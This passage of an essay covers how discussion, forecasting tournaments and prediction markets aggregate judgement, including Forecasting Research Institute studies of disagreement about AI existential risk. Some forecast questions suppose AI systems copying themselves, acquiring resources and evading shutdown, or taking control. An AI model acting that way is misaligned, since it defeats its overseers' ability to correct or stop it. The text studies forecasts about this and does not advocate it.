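1. An organiser sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer alone and give their reasons.
2. The organiser removes the names and sends everyone a summary, typically the median answer, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons, especially those behind unusual answers.
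3. The experts revise their answers or explain why they are keeping them.
4. The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop changing much, or for a fixed number of rounds, and reports the final median.

Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds and harder for them to defer to whoever is most senior. But an organiser who summarises the reasons badly can mislead the whole panel, and an expert may move towards the median just because it is the median.

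Dalkey and Helmer's original experiment shows why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody ever learned the true number, so we can't tell whether the experts became more accurate as their answers converged.

Other researchers tested Delphi panels on questions with known answers, and Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these studies in 1999. The panels were more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. Most of the participants were students, though, and many of the questions could be answered from an almanac.

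### Small groups in a large crowd

Face-to-face discussion can also produce accurate answers if a crowd splits into small groups that don't hear one another. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested this on 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires and reported it in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the preprint of a study published in 2018. The audience answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again in private.

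The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. With 1,400 guesses, nearly all the remaining error was a bias that many people shared, and discussion reduced it. For instance, someone who knows that a storey is about three metres high can improve four other people's estimates of a tower's height. Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person, and discussion produced more accurate answers than any of them. Answering a second time without discussion reduced error by less than 3%.

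After discussion, members of the same group gave similar answers, while different groups moved further apart. Averaging the answers of people from different groups therefore gave 26% less error than averaging those of the same number of people who had talked together, as expected from the formula for correlated errors. A research community could therefore hold several small, separate discussions of a question and average the results, instead of holding one large meeting.

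### Forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead, tested how discussion affects forecasts of future events. It competed in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions were mostly about world politics and economics, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date, and most had answers within a year. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams. Team members shared articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's, and then each gave their own probability.

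Tetlock reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project then put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, and these superforecasters became even more accurate. Because forecasters were assigned at random in the first comparison, it is strong evidence that working in a team helped. It doesn't show that exchanging reasons was responsible, because people may also have worked harder when teammates were relying on them. The elite teams' success is harder to interpret, since their members were already unusually good. Everyone in the tournament also received regular scores, so teams could learn whose reasons to trust, which researchers who forecast events decades away can't do in time.

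### A model of deliberating jurors

In Bauer and Haret's model, people who disagree with the majority reveal their evidence to correct it. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on what people know before they talk. Suppose there are 100 equally strong pieces of evidence, 60 for A and 40 for B, and each member of a very large group has found 31 of them at random. Most members have more evidence for A, so an immediate vote would be correct. But some members have more for B, and between them they hold all 40 pieces that favour it. After they reveal these, everybody has 40 pieces for B and at most 31 for A. Everyone then favours B, the wrong answer, and the discussion ends because nobody disagrees with the majority.

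If each member has found 61 pieces instead, about one person in twenty has more than 40 for A and keeps supporting it. These people reveal all 60 pieces for A, and the group returns to the right answer. With 71 pieces each, most members never stop supporting A. So discussion is safest among people who have already read widely, but Bauer and Haret think people in practice have often read too little.

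In other simulations, people were more likely to come across evidence for one side than for the other. When people had seen little evidence and both sides' evidence was equally easy to find, discussion nearly always led the group to the wrong answer. Discussion led to the right answer much more often when the evidence for it was somewhat harder to find, because its supporters then began as a minority and were the ones who spoke up. If that evidence was too hard to find, the right answer had no supporters to speak for it.

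This strange result comes from the assumption that people in the majority keep quiet. If they also shared their evidence, everyone would see all 100 pieces and choose A. The chair of a real discussion can reduce the danger by asking everyone for evidence on both sides, including those who are happy with how it is going. The model also assumes that people accept all the evidence they hear, which is optimistic.

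### Language models that discuss forecasts

With language models, researchers can vary separately who takes part in a discussion and what each participant knows. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had three small models from different companies chat until they agreed on an answer. Their tasks included counting disks in photographs of a jar and forecasting the 2026 football World Cup. Carro and colleagues also ran their science debates with panels of AI judges, which discussed each debate before giving a final answer. All three studies compared groups of different models with groups of copies of one model:

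| What discussion changed | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Schramm: forecasting error | No improvement | About 4% lower |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues: squared error in counting disks | No improvement | About 16% lower |
| Carro and colleagues: correct answers in panels of seven | 51% before, 48% after | 58% before, 64% after |

Different models seem to contribute different observations, while a copy mostly repeats the others' answers. Discussion among copies can even favour mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer did so only 18% of the time. Forcing such panels to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

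Copies of one model can still gain from discussion if they have read different things. When Li and colleagues divided documents among three copies, discussion lowered the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.178. The improvement depended on sharing reasons, since the score was 0.211 when the copies exchanged only probabilities. A third round of forecasts worsened the score to 0.196, probably because the copies had already shared most of what they knew and were only converging. Schneider and Schramm also gave models different information but found no clear extra benefit. However, that information hadn't made even single models more accurate, so there was little to gain from sharing it.

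Discussion improved the World Cup forecasts for 31 of 44 events. The groups did about as well as the betting market Polymarket, even though the models had no news from the year before the tournament, but a small difference between them would be hard to detect with so few events. The best single model beat the group on three of the study's four tasks, but the best model varied by task. It was Google's for counting and football, and Anthropic's for judging research papers. Discussion is therefore most useful when nobody knows beforehand whom to trust. These studies are not fully independent of the Buenos Aires experiment, because Navajas and Sigman worked on both that experiment and the World Cup study.

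### When discussion adds accuracy

A discussion makes a group more accurate only if someone knows or notices something the others have missed, says it, and gets them to see that it is right. A group can reach agreement without any of this.

Organisers can influence the first two conditions. They can invite people with different evidence and methods, collect everyone's estimate and reasons before anyone speaks, and ask specifically for facts that others may not have. They can also end the discussion when nobody has anything new to add, without requiring a consensus.

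Whether group members can recognise a good point depends on the question. Nearly all these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew or would know within a year or so, because they needed the answers to measure accuracy. Many of the questions were also easy to reason about once someone supplied the missing fact. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is a different kind of question, but discussion could still correct the parts of an argument that people can check, such as a calculation or a description of an experiment, even if nobody can verify the conclusion. It therefore helps if participants write down which fact or argument changed their estimate. If a group's estimates converge and nobody can name a fact or argument that changed theirs, the group has no reason to be more confident than before.

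## Two attempts to resolve disagreement about AI risk by discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice studied whether discussion narrows disagreement about AI risk and what people think would change their minds, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. In both, people who disagreed about AI argued for weeks or months and finished nearly as far apart as they had started. Neither project could show whether discussion made their estimates more accurate, because nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

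### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or existential risk in general, most of them from universities, research laboratories and think tanks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers brought the two sides together. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most people spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other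 people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to share what the others didn't know.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their report on the 2023 project, give the tournament's median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

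Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. The journal version of the study, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side towards the other.

### Scoring the short-range forecasts

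By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
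| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all the scores at once, so the evidence is much weaker than that, perhaps little stronger than the ratio from a single question.

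The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for these climate technologies. Their better AI forecasts may reflect knowledge of AI, or may partly reflect a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly.

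The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores varied), but the median still didn't beat the trend formula.

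The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but its correlations with estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. One therefore can't choose between the two sides by finding out who forecast the past three years best, though one side's risk estimates may still be better than the other's. Few of the scored questions were about AI, and someone who predicts exam scores well can still be wrong about extinction.

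More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, which would do little to settle who was right.

### The adversarial collaboration

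Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with real expertise in machine learning. He admitted that after spending so much time on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought AI was overhyped, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them.

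In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find or test what divides them. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues' long report also has a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*.

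The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The two groups debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. Each pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and could question AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

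The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
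| Concerned group's average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so it is doubtful that they moved towards the other side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like something learned from discussion, namely a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

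Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups kept disagreeing. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed one exception. The concerned group's list included the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, several of them unlikely, but no sceptic mentioned it.

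### Measuring what would change someone's mind

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then needed a way to rank the questions that took into account how likely each event was, because an event that would change everyone's mind isn't much use as a crux if it almost certainly won't happen.

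Value of information measures how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. It uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever turns out to be true. The best possible score is zero.

value of information = expected score after learning the answer − expected score now

Alice, an imaginary forecaster from the report, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The weighted average of the two is 20%, as it should be. Her expected score now, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.8 × log 0.8, or −0.2173. The same calculation gives −0.2575 at 28% and −0.1887 at 15.7%, and weighting those by 35% and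 65% gives −0.2128. The value of information is the difference, about 0.0045.

That number means little unless it is compared with the most Alice could learn. If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, her score would rise by 0.2173, to zero. Her gain from the question about copying and shutdown is about 2% of that, which made the question roughly as informative as the concerned group's best cruxes.

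Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. The strongest crux on this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair of participants for whom the measure took its middle value, a sceptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

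| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combine these into 22% by averaging the log odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives about 21.7 points, so the two can expect to close roughly one point of a gap of nearly 23. (The researchers' own measure, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at 5.35%.)

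Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast is right. Under Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't expect beforehand to move in either direction. Under Blake's forecast of 15%, it is 20.9 points, because he thinks she is overestimating how soon AI will have these abilities and will lower her risk estimate when they fail to appear. In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect finding out whether it happens to narrow the gap between them in percentage points, however much it would change each person's estimate. So discussion can't uncover a good crux of this kind unless the two sides expect different things to happen in the next few years.

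Many popular topics were poor cruxes. Whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, had no value of information for the median person on either side. Whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 had high value of information for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would show. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous, others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

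The sceptics' low estimates also limited how far any crux could move them. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%, because that chance alone would put her present estimate above 0.1%. If each participant could learn the answer to their own best question, the median sceptic would gain about 10% of the maximum and the median concerned participant about 5%. Those figures are probably a little too high, because most of the forecasts behind them took ten minutes, and picking each person's best result out of more than thirty tends to select some overestimates.

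### Waiting for one's peers

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative one for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move. The concerned participant's drop implies that the researchers' change of mind is about five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

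This makes sense as a way to cover evidence that nobody has thought of yet. Unlike a question about METR's tests, which covers one kind of evidence, a question about five alignment researchers covers everything they might see by 2030, as interpreted by people whose judgement the concerned group already trusts. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely, although they can't rule out that people just follow their peers.

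A crux of this kind is informative but not much help. A sceptic learns that she would change her mind if people who reason as she does had changed theirs, but not what would change theirs. By 2030 she would also have seen most of the same evidence herself, and if she had already updated on it, updating on their change of mind as well would count that evidence twice. If everyone on one side waited for the others to change their minds first, nobody would, however good the evidence was.

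It also made the disagreement harder to resolve. The concerned group would have taken some notice if superforecasters changed their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates if those researchers changed their minds. That question would therefore push the median pair furthest apart. One sceptic said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he didn't see why he should follow them later.

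### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people can't knowingly go on disagreeing. The theorem, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises, concerns people who meet four conditions:

- They have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would hold before seeing any evidence.
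- They update by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge, so both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.
- Their rationality is common knowledge too.

Two such people must have the same probability, even if they have never shown each other their evidence.

To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that Ann assigns a claim a probability of 30% and Ben assigns it 50%. Ann may have seen different evidence in each of the situations that this common knowledge leaves open, but her probability is 30% in all of them. Someone who shared their prior and knew only what is common knowledge would therefore also assign 30%. By the same argument about Ben, that person would assign 50%. No one can assign both, so Ann and Ben's differing probabilities can't be common knowledge.

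At the end of the collaboration, the two medians were about 200 times apart in odds, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. The participants probably did know each other's probabilities, since they had spent two months discussing their forecasts on a shared platform. Common knowledge of rationality failed openly. One sceptic wrote that the other team spent too much time in ideological silos imagining doom, and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. If I think you weigh evidence badly, I learn little about the evidence from your probability, and the theorem gives me no reason to move towards it.

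The condition of identical priors is harder to judge. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls it problematic, and the two groups did describe different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. But both are beliefs about history that people got from evidence, whereas Aumann's prior comes before all evidence. People who had the same prior in his sense and knew the same history would have to disagree about something else, such as which part of history is the right comparison for AI.

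### Explanations for the deadlock

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This fits the METR crux, where a positive answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold.

Each side accused the other of relying on a long chain of events. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and the concerned group said that survival would require many things to go right. Suppose five independent things each have an even chance of going well. The risk of extinction is 3% if all five must go badly to cause it, but 97% if all five must go well to prevent it. Counting steps therefore can't settle the dispute until people agree on whether extinction or survival is the outcome that requires them.

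In a similar exchange among commenters on the institute's summary, one suggested that the concerned group needed longer arguments only because they were predicting a break with the past, so the burden of explanation fell on them. Another replied that this might be true but didn't help them, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. He thought the argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was a very strong sign that it wasn't good enough. This failure would be stronger evidence if the superforecasters' record covered questions like this one. Their usual questions closed within a year or so, and in the tournament they had underestimated the speed of AI progress.

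Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They argue that the lack of change in views would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but not if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs, with little risk of embarrassment because the answers would not be known for a long time. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried the others were.

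The first finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will be manageable until it becomes much more capable than people, and deadly afterwards, would make the same forecasts. The second finding is stronger evidence, though people surrounded by others who share their worries could overestimate how common those worries are without any wish to protect their beliefs. A commenter argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right. Superforecasters also have something to lose, such as a reputation for not getting carried away, but probably less.

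The lack of feedback would make all these problems worse. Nobody in either study could get a score for a forecast about 2100, so each side could keep its own view of which arguments deserve trust. This is probably the most important of these explanations because it allows the others to persist, though neither study can prove that.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The two groups may have had quite different disasters in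 mind, though, because the list of bad outcomes included a large fall in human well-being as well as extinction.

### Recruitment and wording

The collaboration can't show how hard it generally is to change people's minds about AI, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had already been through the tournament's four months of argument, and anyone whose estimate had risen above 1% because of those arguments wasn't eligible. Staff at Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. Each side had only eleven people, so one person's change of mind could shift a median noticeably.

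The two sides were also treated unevenly. The sceptics had a reading list and sessions with experts who were worried about AI, and they put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case persuades anyone else.

Some questions were hard to interpret. For example, when participants estimated the risk if governments adopted strict AI rules, they could consider the effect of the rules or what their adoption would suggest about how alarming AI had become. The researchers think most people did the latter. Participants also complained that the outcome of some questions would depend on who judged them. The definition of catastrophe excluded a future in which AI takes control but people survive, and one concerned participant lowered his or her estimate partly by shifting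 some probability from catastrophe to that outcome.

Lasting disagreement is common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some updating, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run an experiment together, which the AI participants couldn't do to test their views about the year 2100.

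### A public talk at Harvard

People who know less about AI risk seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They chose a probability range for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded.

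| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so different starting points don't explain why the newcomers moved more. Hearing a familiar argument again provides no new evidence, so the experts' stable estimates, and some of the deadlock in the collaboration, may be the result of good updating. But that can't explain why people who had considered the same arguments disagreed so much to begin with.

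The newcomers may equally have moved too far. They had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, so they could have guessed what it would argue and allowed for that beforehand. People also became more confident as they moved, which Kestin and Soares treat as further evidence of updating, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same confidence with a bad argument. Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, but it compares explanations of why more people went up than down and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

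The study had no comparison group and no later survey, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Attendees were already far more worried than most people, with a median answer of 40–60% before anyone spoke, and some may have felt pressure to agree afterwards. The result in the expert row depends on two people who changed their answers. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally able sceptic, and survey them again six months later. If each audience moved towards the view of the speaker it heard and stayed there, some of the beliefs in a community that recruits through talks would depend on who gave the talks.

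## Prediction markets and their limits for AI safety questions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future event. Traders with mistaken beliefs tend to lose money to those with better ones, which gives people who argue about AI risk a reason to be careful. Without a market, they can be wrong for years and lose nothing. Anyone can also read the price as a rough probability. Such markets work fairly well for some AI safety questions, such as whether an experimental result will hold up, but badly or not at all for the largest ones.

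### How a price comes to reflect beliefs

A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 if an experiment replicates and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 60 cents, someone who gives the experiment a 75% chance of replicating expects to gain 15 cents by buying, and someone who gives it 40% expects to gain 20 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody wants to trade. Anyone who then learns something new can profit by trading on it, which moves the price towards their new estimate.

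A market's price can differ from its traders' average belief. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* treats the price as a probability only "with some caveats", one of which concerns how people bet. Suppose 100 traders have equal amounts of money, and 60 of them put the chance that an experiment will replicate at 90% while 40 put it at 50%, for an average of 74%. If they all stake everything on the side they prefer, the price settles at 60 cents, where the two sides' money buys equal numbers of contracts. If they each stake only the share of their money that they think will make it grow fastest in the long run, the price settles at 74 cents, the average belief weighted by money. If the experiment replicates, the 60 optimists gain money and so have more influence on the next price.

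### Hanson's plan for scientific disputes

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, proposed using prediction markets to settle scientific controversies. He argued that academics gain more from telling a good story than from being right, because their colleagues decide on grants and tenure long before anyone knows who was right. He wanted scientists to back their claims with at least a token bet, and newspapers to report the odds as the current scientific consensus.

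His main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Wegener could have offered to bet on the theory at odds implying a 20% chance that it was true. Geologists who called it impossible would have had to bet against him or let the 20% estimate stand. The bet would have been a poor investment, though. Contracts bought at 20 cents and sold by his heirs at 95 cents fifty years later would have earned about 3.2% a year. The main benefit would have been a public price that his opponents couldn't lower by ridicule alone.

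Hanson also thought that funders could pay for answers without choosing who should find them. In an invented story, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, secretly bets on the result while the market puts the chance of a high mass at 4%, then publishes, sells when the chance has fallen to 0.7%, and earns $400,000. But at those prices it would make only two or three cents on each contract, so it would need to stake about $15 million. A market is an expensive way to fund research that confirms what most people already think. It also rewards researchers for keeping results secret until they have placed their bets.

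Hanson expected his plan to suit questions where evidence eventually points clearly to one answer, but he had doubts about questions such as the morality of abortion. AI safety includes questions of the first kind, such as whether a method detects lies in a language model, and of the second, such as whether a 5% risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

An ordinary market needs two people who want opposite trades at the same time. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a program that will always trade, at a cost its sponsor can limit in advance. It builds on proper scoring rules, which are rewards for forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Each trader replaces the current probability with her own and later receives (or pays) the difference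 between the two scores:

payment = b × ln(new probability of what happened ÷ old probability of what happened)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sponsor chooses b. With b = 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 60% gains $18.2 if the event happens and loses $22.3 if it doesn't. This is equivalent to buying about 40.5 shares for $22.3, where each share pays $1 if the event happens. The number of shares is b times the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds, which here is 100 × ln(1.5).

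If she believes the chance is 60%, she does best by moving the price exactly there:

| Price after her trade | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +$9.5 | −$10.5 | +$1.5 |
| 60% | +$18.2 | −$22.3 | +$2.0 |
| 65% | +$26.2 | −$35.7 | +$1.5 |
| 70% | +$33.6 | −$51.1 | −$0.2 |

When many people trade in turn, the intermediate scores cancel out, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last prices. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor loses the most when traders end up certain of the right answer. That loss is 100 × ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade. If the price ends at 90% and the event doesn't happen, the traders together lose $161 to the sponsor.

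### Markets on whether studies replicate

Researchers have tested Hanson's idea most thoroughly on replications in psychology and economics. Anna Dreber and colleagues reported the first large test in 2015, and Colin Camerer and colleagues reported another in 2018, on experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these with two similar projects. In each project, researchers answered a survey about how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded for about two weeks with tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money. In the table, a forecast is right if it was at least 50% and the finding replicated, or below 50% and it didn't.

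| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, tested by many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets' overall lead over the surveys, seven findings out of 103, could easily be chance. Market prices were also closer to the outcomes, with an average error of 0.38 against 0.42 for the average survey answer, a statistically significant difference. But much of that advantage came from market prices being more extreme than the average survey answers. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

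Traders were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Low prices were therefore more informative than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, compared with 47 of the other 72.

A simple rule would have done about as well as the traders. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower (a small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a result) replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28% of the time. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time. Trading also showed no sign of helping in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, which covered 29 claims. The market's opening prices, which were based on p-values, were correct for 76% of the claims. Its prices after trading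 were correct for 69%, and a survey was correct for 72%. The drop after trading amounts to only two claims, so it shows little.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a weaker relationship. The correlation with replication outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers. Traders again expected too many successes, predicting 70% when 57% occurred. The researchers concluded that markets should complement replications, not replace them.

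The largest effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers and sampled 3,900 papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of the 274 claims it tested (55%) replicated. The Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes the programme's human experts as "reasonably accurate" at forecasting replication. To deserve that description, they would have to be right more than 55% of the time, because anyone could reach 55% by predicting that every claim would replicate.

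These results support asking researchers to predict a replication's outcome beforehand, since researchers know a good deal that citations don't show. The results are a much weaker reason to build a market when a survey costs less and does nearly as well.

### AI safety questions that suit a market

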